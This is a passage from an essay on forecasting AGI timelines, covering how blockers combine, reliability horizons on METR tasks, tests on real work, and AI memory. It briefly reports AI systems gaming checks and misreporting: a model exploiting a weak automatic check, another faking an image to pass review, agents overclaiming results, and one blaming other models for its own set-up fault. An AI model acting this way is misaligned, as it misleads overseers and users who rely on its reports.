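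titotal's remaining complaint was that the gaps are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can validate them. Lifland and Jurkovic had an answer of sorts. They tied every gap to a milestone that someone could measure, which makes each estimate a forecast that can turn out wrong. But they acknowledged that no benchmark for those milestones existed yet, and "other gaps" has no milestone except the superhuman coder itself.

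### In sequence, in parallel or all at once

Two people can agree about every blocker on a list and still get very different dates. Suppose there are three blockers, and each has a 70% chance of falling within three years. If they are independent, the chance that all three fall in time is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

or about 34%. If one advance would remove all of them, the chance is 70%. It could also be as low as 10% if success on one made success on the others less likely, for instance because they compete for the same researchers.

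Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a correlation of 0.7 between the sizes of their gaps, because if one gap is hard to close, the others probably are too. Applying the same correlation to the three invented blockers gives a 53% chance that all of them are overcome in time.

The length of the list also affects the forecast. Someone who splits each of the three blockers into two, and gives each of the six a 70% chance, gets 12% for all six if they are independent. The forecast becomes far more pessimistic even though nothing about AI has changed. A longer list should come with higher odds for each item, or with more correlation between them.

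Order has just as large an effect. Suppose each blocker takes two years on average, with the same chance of falling in any month however long people have already worked on it (an exponential distribution). If researchers can start on one only after removing the last, the average total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 years. If they work on all three at once, the first falls after an average of two-thirds of a year, the second a year later, and the third two years after that:

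2 × (1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 3.67 years

| How the three blockers fall | Average wait | Median wait | Chance that all fall within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, independently | 6 years | 5.3 years | 19% |
| In sequence, each taking equally long | 6 years | 4.2 years | 39% |
| In parallel, independently | 3.7 years | 3.2 years | 47% |
| All at once | 2 years | 1.4 years | 78% |

The second row shows the effect of correlation on a sequence. The average stays at six years, but both early and late dates become more likely, because if one blocker is solved quickly or slowly, the other two are as well. The chance of waiting over 12 years rises from 6% to 14%. The benchmarks-and-gaps model also includes correlation, which helps explain why Lifland's 80% interval was so wide.

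Adding up the gaps works only if each one covers the time still needed after the earlier ones have closed. Lifland and Jurkovic tried to estimate them this way. Lifland allowed only 1.4 months for parallel projects because an AI that had passed the earlier milestones would already have most of the necessary skills. But a forecaster who estimates each blocker from scratch and adds up the results is assuming that nobody works on a blocker until the previous one is solved. AI companies work on memory, vision and reliability at the same time, so the sum would usually give too late a date.

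*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) offers some evidence on how closely different abilities move together. Across four benchmarks, a single underlying factor accounted for 92% of the variation in scores in 2023–2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived. Four benchmarks are very few, and a correlation between test scores isn't the same as a correlation between the dates when blockers are solved. Still, the drop is a reason not to assume that general progress will remove every blocker together. Khoja and Hiscott used roughly that assumption to justify their optimism about physical understanding.

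### Which blockers do forecasters name?

The next table lists the blockers that forecasters and researchers name in this and earlier sections. It is only a sample, so the number of entries in a column doesn't show how widely people in the field share a concern. Two of the rows come from Khoja and Hiscott, who report that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that memory was a key missing capability, and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks an understanding of the physical world may need more fundamental advances.

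| Source | Reliability | Long, unsupervised work | Learning and memory | Model of the world | Other blockers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Hallucinations | | Continual learning | Intuitive physics, spatial navigation | Abstract reasoning |
| Khoja and Hiscott | Hallucinations | | Continual learning | Intuitive physics, spatial navigation | Visual reasoning |
| Lifland and Jurkovic | 80% success on month-long tasks | Vague goals, several projects at once | | | Large codebases, specialised skills, cost and speed |
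| FutureSearch | As above | As above | Remembering many people's changing goals | | As above, and possibly training data |
| Hassabis | | | Memory | | |
| LeCun | | | | Physical understanding | |
| Genewein and colleagues | | | | | High-quality data |
| Todd | | | | | Money, electricity, chips, data, researchers |
| Whitfill and Wu | | | | | Computing power for experiments |

Some cells are blank partly because the sources have different targets. A superhuman coder doesn't need intuitive physics, and the ten-ability score has no separate entry for working unsupervised for weeks. The sources also disagree about how serious the same blocker is. Genewein and colleagues think AI may get past a shortage of data fairly smoothly by training on its own interactions with simulations and the real world. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away,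 and Khoja and Hiscott replied that one breakthrough and ordinary research would be enough.

Lifland and Jurkovic rightly included a row for blockers that no one has noticed, but they made it small. It accounts for 13% of the sum of Lifland's medians, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. Lifland and Jurkovic gave no reasons for their figures, and FutureSearch's published reasons are identical to those it gave for the feedback gap.

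In the ten-ability forecast, an unlisted blocker can't delay a score above 95%, because the list defines the score, but it can make the score less meaningful. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their measure doesn't directly predict automation, so using Khoja's date to forecast AI doing most people's jobs requires another estimate. If there is a 50% chance that a model passes 95% by the end of 2028, and a 70% chance that a model with that score could do those jobs, the chance of having a model that could do them by then is 35%, plus any chance that a lower-scoring model could. A lower-scoring model might be enough because companies may find a way around a blocker before anyone removes it.

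## Why might the last stretch of reliability take longest?

Several lists of blockers include reliability, and some researchers expect it to be among the last to go. Their argument has three premises:

- Much valuable work requires a very low error rate.
- Errors accumulate over the steps of a task, so longer tasks need a lower error rate per step.
- Each further cut in the error rate takes as much effort as the last.

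Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that making a system reliable is a "march of nines". A demo that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% of the time has two, and he said each nine takes the same amount of work. He thinks production software needs many nines, as cars do, because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data.

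In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responds to claims that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's famous chart by solving nearly everything on it. He complains that the chart requires only 50% success. He points out that the AI still has plenty of room to improve on the same tasks if it has to succeed 80% of the time, and more at 95%.

If every step has to go right, an AI with 99% accuracy per step completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete it 95% of the time, the AI needs about 99.95% accuracy per step, or one-twentieth as many errors. Completing a 1,000-step task at the same rate requires cutting the error rate by another factor of ten.

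If each extra nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes equal effort, the last stretch is long because it contains several nines, while an impressive demo needs only one. The last nine would take no longer than the first, and later nines could come faster if companies keep increasing their effort. Ord told 80,000 Hours about a much steeper relationship, in which halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computation. At that rate, one more nine would take about 10²⁰ times as much. But AI's success on METR's tasks has improved far faster than this, so the relationship is a poor guide to how quickly AI will stop failing at them.

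### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how errors accumulate. An AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of the time a person would need. Its chance of success then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, and its 50% time horizon h is its half-life. For a task of length t, the chance of success is

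S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

and the horizon at any other success rate p is

t(p) = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times as long. The table applies the model to a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the top of METR's reliable range. The last two columns show how long after the 50% horizon reaches a given length the stricter horizon reaches it too.

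| Success required | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon | Delay at 4 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 5 hours 9 minutes | 7 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2 hours 26 minutes | 11 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 14 minutes | 24 months | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 83 seconds | 38 months | 66 months |

In Ord's model, as in Karpathy's account, every nine takes about the same amount of work. Each nine beyond 99% takes 3.3 doublings of the horizon, which is 13 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower one. Karpathy recalled that Tesla gained perhaps two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. His count is too rough for the similarity to the model's figures to mean much.

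A forecaster who requires 99% success instead of 80% has to add about 18 months if horizons double every four months, and 31 months if they double every seven.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR's original paper found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a somewhat larger gap than Ord's model predicts. The ratio has varied a good deal between models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
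|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, enlarged task set | 5 hours 20 minutes | probably 42 minutes | 0.13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | 0.25 or less |
| Prediction of the constant-rate model | | | 0.32 |

The first result for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, supports Marcus less strongly than it appears to. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that the model's 50% horizon was the longest yet measured, while its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models. METR gets both numbers from a single curve with two adjustable parameters, so, as it explained in January 2026, an AI that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon even if it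 hasn't become any worse at easy ones.

The 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview, which Naam reads from METR's chart, is evidence against this. The 50% and 80% horizons both grew about sixteenfold in the little over a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had also found nearly identical doubling times, 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. Marcus is right that AI can do much less at 80% reliability, and this delays when it can handle tasks of a given length, but so far the 80% horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% horizon.

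Nobody knows whether the trend at 99% reliability matches the trends at 50% and 80%. METR expects it to, because those two are so similar, but has no direct measurements. METR estimates that measuring it would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no mistakes in the tasks. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a fault, no AI could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

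Even the 80% horizon depends heavily on the statistical model used. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length and estimated that the best model had an 80% horizon of about 5 or 6 minutes on a randomly chosen task, compared with METR's estimate of 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's model treated errors in the estimated task times as differences in difficulty. Moss admitted misdescribing METR's method but stood by the estimate, provided the recorded task times are accurate.

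This disagreement moves the date by less than its size suggests. In Moss's model, counting randomly chosen tasks instead of typical ones delays a one-month 80% horizon from February 2029 to October 2030 if growth is steady, and from February 2028 to January 2029 under one form of accelerating growth.

Horizons are even shorter on companies' own work. At 80% success, Naam estimates them at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

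### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

If an AI that has got through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second, long tasks are easier than Ord's model predicts. Hamilton (2026) tested this on METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter κ to Ord's formula:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

When κ is 1, the risk of failure stays constant, as Ord had assumed. The risk falls as a task goes on if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton estimated a κ of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people, and suggested that people were better at recovering from their mistakes. Ord abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because of these results.

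For the same 50% horizon, an AI whose risk of failure falls during a task does better on very long tasks but fails more often on short ones, which makes high reliability harder to reach. A lower κ makes this effect stronger. With a κ of 0.6, an AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 99% horizon of 50 seconds, compared with 14 minutes if the failure rate were constant.

These extrapolations are very fragile, though. METR's own curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve, but Ord notes that METR's gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, and he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". The formula can also go badly wrong when applied to humans. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and with Hamilton's κ the formula would give them a 99% horizon of 0.06 seconds.

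In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) found a more basic problem with the conclusion that the risk falls. The data come from different tasks, and long tasks may differ from short ones. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of failing per minute on half of all tasks and a 10% chance on the rest. It almost never completes the riskier tasks when they last an hour, so nearly all of its hour-long successes are on the safer ones. The average risk per minute seems to fall from 5.5% to about 1%, even though it stays constant within each task.

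Zhao therefore used repeated runs of the same tasks from METR's two public data releases. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout each task, requiring two successful runs is like doubling the task's length and should halve the 50% horizon. The horizon should shrink by more than half if the risk falls during the task, and by less than half if the risk rises. It shrank by less than half for all five leading models in the older release.

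The newer release gave weaker results. Three of five leading models showed a rising risk when Zhao compared only runs started at different times, to avoid shared technical faults, but none of ten models did when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed. Even a rising risk could mean either that mistakes build up during a task or that long tasks are harder for AI than their length suggests. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing agents on the same task at several lengths. They could also follow each agent step by step, as *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does over episodes of up to 20 steps.

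The repeated runs give no evidence that AI becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on, so there is less reason than Ord thought to abandon the assumption of a constant failure rate. But they also don't show that the rate is constant.

### How consistent are agents?

AI agents usually get the same result each time they attempt one of METR's tasks. According to Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs of a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

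Another analysis, published by Merlet Echavarría in October 2026, measured the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. According to Zhao, this length was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. If the failure rate were constant, it would be four times shorter. Agents are therefore more consistent than Ord's original model implies, though an agent that fails the same task every time also counts as consistent.

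Reliability also depends on how well performance holds up when conditions change. When METR switched testing software in early 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and new software. METR reports that GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, but the other three models' results did not differ significantly. Part of the variation was noise, and no small set of tasks seemed to be responsible for it.

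METR's tasks may also make agents look more reliable than they would be elsewhere. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks punish single mistakes. An agent that breaks something in a test can often fix it and still pass, but an agent that deletes a customer database may be unable to restore it.

### Repairing, checking and trying again

The claim that errors accumulate assumes that they go uncorrected. Suppose an AI makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten. That leaves an error rate of 0.1% per step, which raises its chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%. METR's original paper gives some evidence that AI was already getting better at correcting its mistakes. METR's staff read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and a similar number by a newer model. They found that the newer model was much better at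 adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the same action, though it still struggled when the task gave no clear feedback.

Checking work can also take less effort than doing it. If an AI produces a correct result 80% of the time, and a checker accepts every correct result but catches only 90% of wrong ones, then 97.6% of accepted results are correct (0.80 / 0.82). A second, equally accurate checker that makes independent mistakes would raise this to 99.8%. But checkers often miss the same errors, especially if they use the same model. An AI may also learn to exploit a weak automatic check, as METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol doing.

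With a reliable checker, an AI can retry a task when it fails. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, four attempts produce at least one success 94% of the time. Retrying helps real agents much less because they tend to get the same result each time they attempt a given task. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks close to its 50% horizon, so retrying could help only with those. If each attempt at those tasks had a 50% chance, four attempts would raise its success rate across all the tasks near the horizon from 50% to only 65%.

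Consistent failures have an advantage if the company can predict them, because it can give those tasks to people. Suppose an AI would fail at 10 tasks out of 100, but it hands the 15 it is least sure about to people, including nine of those it would have failed. It then succeeds at 84 of the remaining 85, or almost 99%. This depends on the AI's calibration, or how well its confidence matches its actual chance of being right.

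These methods seriously weaken the argument for work with accurate tests that are easy to run, such as much of programming and mathematics. They help much less where mistakes are serious and hard to notice. In its January note, METR says that some tasks of this kind are worth automating only at 98% success or more. It also warns that halving how often a person has to step in may not halve the person's work, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated.

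### People also make mistakes

Many people don't meet a high standard of reliability. METR's human testers succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, although METR notes that they often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, counting people's failed attempts raised AI's horizons by 28–47%, because it implied that the tasks were harder than their recorded times suggested. If horizons double every four months, that increase equals only about two months of progress.

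The human testers' success rate fell less than AI's as tasks got longer. At Ord's constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at only about 6% of tasks lasting 12 hours, but they managed more than 20%. They may have been better at recovering from mistakes, but the testers also varied in ability, and the strongest would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

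Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, Karpathy had what he called a perfect ride in a car from Waymo, Google's self-driving project, and thought the technology was very close. In October 2025 he still didn't consider it finished. Waymo had few cars, the service was not yet economical, and he suspected that its remote staff were more involved than passengers realised.

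Patel had several objections to using this history to forecast AI. One was that much of the delay may have come from teaching cars to perceive the world and to handle unusual situations with common sense. Language models already have some of this ability, so moving them into a new kind of work might be more like taking a working self-driving car to another city. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this ability the models had without further work, and said they still had many gaps.

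Patel also argued that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car, and Karpathy agreed that software is much easier to change and spread than anything physical. Patel noted that people often attribute the slow progress of self-driving to the severe harm accidents can cause. Karpathy thinks production software has the same problem, because a failure can do almost unlimited damage.

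The history of self-driving cars is good evidence that a convincing demo can come decades before a dependable product, but weaker evidence about how long AI's last gains in reliability will take. A car can't undo a crash, while a programming agent can run its code in a safe copy of the system and discard what fails. The comparison is therefore more useful for surgery or controlling a power grid than for AI research.

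### Human-level performance or a condition of deployment?

The milestone determines whether a forecast has to include the last nines of reliability. High-level machine intelligence has to do every task better than people, so it must match the low error rates of pilots and surgeons. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to match experts' reliability in almost all cognitive work.

The Automated Coder needs less reliability, because human programmers make mistakes too and a company can test code before using it. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore required 80% success on month-long tasks as one of their steps towards a superhuman coder. In Ord's model, an 80% horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, corresponds to a 50% horizon of 519 hours. Reaching that from a 50% horizon of 16 hours takes five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Reaching 50% success on month-long tasks would take 14 months.

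Some demands for reliability go beyond human performance. Patel estimates that a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles. An AI that does equally well on the same roads has reached human level at driving, even if regulators refuse to allow it until it is ten times safer. Under Ord's model, that tenfold improvement would delay deployment by 13 to 23 months. Karpathy expects law, insurance and public attitudes to cause further delays of this kind. Such delays belong in a forecast of AI's use, but not in a forecast of when it first matches people.

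## Can AI systems work alone for weeks and learn on the job?

An AI that rarely makes mistakes may still need someone to tell it what to do and whether the result is good. Autonomy means choosing, carrying out and checking work with little supervision. A long task can require little autonomy. For example, porting a large program to another programming language can take people months, but they can answer almost every question about what the new program should do by checking the old one.

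When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it advised programmers to pick a job they expected to take a week, start the model on it and check back in the morning. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic also told them to let the model interview them about what they wanted and to give it criteria for success. The programmer still chose the job, supplied the missing information and decided what counted as finished.

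Many jobs come with less help. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, gives the example of drafting a company's next marketing campaign. An AI would have to search internal files for facts about the product, its buyers and the results of earlier campaigns. It might also have to work out what the marketing director really wants, get answers from busy colleagues, and decide when the draft is good enough without a test to confirm it.

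Forecasters disagree about how much delay this adds. For vague goals without tests, Jurkovic allowed three months and FutureSearch 18.

### Tests on real work

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which made them bad at judging when to keep improving their output.

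These percentages are the share of an employee's requirements that the work met, not the chance of success. Work that scores 82% still needs a person to find and fix what is wrong with it.

An earlier round in October shows more clearly what went wrong. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then treated these failures as a key finding about the models instead of a fault in its own set-up. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement.

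Several facts limit what we can conclude from "none on any task". Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. In the November round, two Claude models also reached the standard of a contractor, though not an employee, at analysing a data centre. All of this work comes from one small organisation.

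The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the index contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9. The AI gets the client's brief and files and has up to 24 hours to do the work. Human evaluators then compare the result with the professional's, and the AI passes if a reasonable client would accept its work.

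The best agent passed 2.5% of the time in the original *Remote Labor Index* (2025) paper. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. According to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, about twice GPT-6 Astra's score.

The score has doubled about every three months, which can't continue, because two more doublings would take it past 100%. It makes more sense to extrapolate the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. They rose 27-fold in just over a year, from 0.026 to 0.70. Another 27-fold rise would bring the pass rate to 95%, in late 2027 if the pace holds. The pace could easily slow, because part of the past rise came from better software around the models, including a second agent that criticises the work and sends it back for revision. The remaining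 projects may also depend on things that AI can't yet do at all. In July the Center for AI Safety gave transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as examples.

On these projects, success was no less likely when the work would take a person longer. Forecasts that use time horizons assume that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, which holds reasonably well for software. But forecasters can't rely on a one-month horizon alone to predict when remote work in general will be automated.

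The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. After calibration on older models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and evaluators could only spot this by opening the 3D model. Checking such work takes many of the same skills as doing it, so an AI that lacks those skills can't make up for the gap by reviewing its own results.

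A client has already chosen each of these projects and written the brief. GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November, leaves more for the AI to find out. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a GDPx task in which the AI joins a simulated private equity deal and must find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. The best model completed 12% of the work across eleven fields, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology and cybersecurity, but they don't explain the zeros in finance and law.

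AI does far better when someone has narrowed down the question. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test with specific questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. The model is newer than those in the original GDPx results, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the missing context probably explains much of such a wide gap.

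Inside AI companies too, agents do better at some kinds of work than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them.

### Runs that lasted for days

Several AI runs in 2026 lasted for days and produced impressive results. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an Anthropic engineer had Fable 5.2 build an operating system from scratch. The model worked for eight days without a break, directing more than a thousand other agents as they wrote and checked the code. The resulting system boots on a laptop and has permanent file storage, windows, a login screen and an installer. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI ported the 500,000-line codebase of Bun, a tool for running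 JavaScript programs, to another programming language in under two weeks.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that AI also took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to write it in a language that a computer can check. Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* adds that 1,000 agents did this with minimal human intervention, and that an earlier attempt with an unreleased Claude model had taken 11 days. If every agent worked the whole time, they put in a total of 30,000 hours, or 15 working years. But that isn't a time horizon of 15 years, because the agents could split up the work, and no single agent had to keep track of its work for more than 30 hours.

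Mathematicians had known a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s. Finding a new proof leaves much more to the AI, which has to choose an approach, notice when it is failing and try another. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The conjecture limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems. The proof is strong evidence that AI can direct its own work for days at a time.

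Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. This is weaker evidence that AI can tell when work is good enough, because the proof checker Lean does that job in mathematics, and Lean accepts any correct proof, however clumsy. The Lean version was 17.4 million lines long. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. So Claude could shorten the proof, but someone at Anthropic first had to decide that this was worth doing.

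AI agents can fall short even when there is a clear measure of success. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) challenged agents to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recently published human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best methods achieved only 15% of the human method's gains, and Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

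thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at hard problems but poor at judging what people want. thezvi suspects that it tends to pursue whatever an AI grader would reward, and reports that it often expands a job beyond what the user intended. This is one reviewer's opinion, but it fits GPT-6.2 Astra's low score on Epoch's tasks.

Fable 5.2 seems better with loose instructions. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, asked it to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take up no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about public projects before they went out to bid. It then read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues, and wrote a marketing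 plan. This is a better example of autonomy than the operating system because the model had to choose the work itself. Its ability to run the business would be harder to judge from a demonstration, because that would involve dealing with customers for months and changing the plan when they don't buy.

How much these blockers delay a forecast depends on the milestone. A company can give an Automated Coder clear goals and write tests for its code. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to choose which questions to study, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to handle both private equity deals and mathematical proofs.

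### Ways for an AI to remember

Working for weeks also requires memory. An AI model's abilities come from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these normally stay fixed after a company releases the model. Anything the model learns on the job has to stay available outside the weights, or the company has to train the model again.

| Method | Where the information is | Main weakness |
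|---|---|---|
| Long context | In the text that the model is currently processing | Space runs out, and rereading costs money |
| Stored notes | In files that the AI writes for itself | The AI has to notice what matters and put it into words |
| Retrieval | In a collection of documents that the AI can search | The AI may not know what to look for |
| Weight updates | In the model itself | New training can damage old skills |

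The leading models of September 2026 had contexts of about a million tokens, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. That is roughly 750,000 English words. A person who read, heard and wrote 25,000 words every working day would need six weeks to fill a context that size. An agent can fill it much sooner, because every file it opens and every step of its reasoning takes up space.

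A full context is also expensive to use. At September's prices, GPT-6 Astra cost $1 per million previously processed tokens it reread, and Claude Fable 5.1 cost 25 cents. A thousand steps with a full context would therefore cost about $1,000 with Astra or $250 with Fable. Agents save space by summarising earlier work or moving it into notes, and later retrieve only what they need. Notes and retrieved documents have to go back into the context before the model can use them, and none of this changes the model itself.

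Updating the weights would make learning permanent, but the same weights support many skills. A toy model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows the problem. It receives two numbers, a and b, and answers

w₁a + w₂b

After some training both weights are 1, so the model correctly answers 2 for the input (1, 1). Now someone trains it to answer 3 for the input (1, 0). Because b is zero, only w₁ affects the answer, and training raises w₁ to 3. The model has learned the new case, but it now answers 4 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would get both cases right, but the new training leaves w₂ at 1.

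Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after a small neural network that had learned to add one to other numbers lost that skill while learning to add two. Mixing old examples into the new training helps, if the developer still has them and has the resources to train on them again. In the toy model, this would lead to the weights that solve both cases.

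Another remedy is to discourage changes to the weights that matter most for old skills. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a version of this in 2017, in which training minimises

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

L_new is the error on the new task, wᵢ* is the old value of weight i, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old skills depend on that weight. A large λ protects old skills but makes new ones harder to learn, and someone has to choose that trade-off again with each update. A company whose model learned separately for every customer would also have many versions to store and test.

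### Does missing on-the-job learning delay AGI?

Patel argued in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, that language models' inability to learn on the job is an obstacle to human-level AI. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools from these models for podcast tasks such as rewriting transcripts and choosing clips, and rated them 5 out of 10. His main complaint was that they didn't improve. A mediocre employee can get better through months of practice and correction, but with a model, Patel could only rewrite the instructions, which conveyed only what he could put into words. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong.

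Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to do his business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing people for missing invoices. His date for AI learning on the job as well as a person, in any white-collar work, was 2032. The near-zero finance scores on GDPx are consistent with the tax forecast. But the Remote Labor Index results show how quickly a low score can rise, so the finance scores are weak evidence about 2028.

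The size of the delay depends partly on how good an AI is on its first day. Suppose a new employee starts at 40% of an expert's output and closes half of the remaining gap every three months. The employee overtakes an AI that stays at 60% in under two months, but needs nearly eight months to overtake one that stays at 90%. In practice, the AI would improve too, because AI companies release better models several times a year. But a new release won't have information about a particular company's customers unless someone supplies it.

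One reply to Patel is that AI can learn enough within its context. Khoja and Hiscott quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying in August 2025 that models already learn this way, and that developers could train them to do it better or update their weights while they process the context. On this view, continual learning needs only ideas close to those researchers already have.

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 supports the reply. The model did much worse without software that preserved its reasoning between requests. No weights changed, so the difference came from what the model could remember while playing. MindStudio says this set-up is arguably fair if the products people use also preserve reasoning, though it makes comparisons with older models misleading. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says the model has become more efficient at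 learning to explore unfamiliar environments. The model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

The operating system also supports this, because much of what the agents needed to know after a week was in the code they had already written, which they could reread at any time.

These successes cover only part of what Patel has in mind. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* distinguishes learning how to solve a hard problem over a few days from getting better at selling a product over 500 sales pitches. ARC-AGI-3 and the mathematical proofs are good evidence of the first kind of learning. There is much less public evidence of AI steadily improving at one job over months, and it is hard to see how the salesperson's skill would fit into a file of notes.

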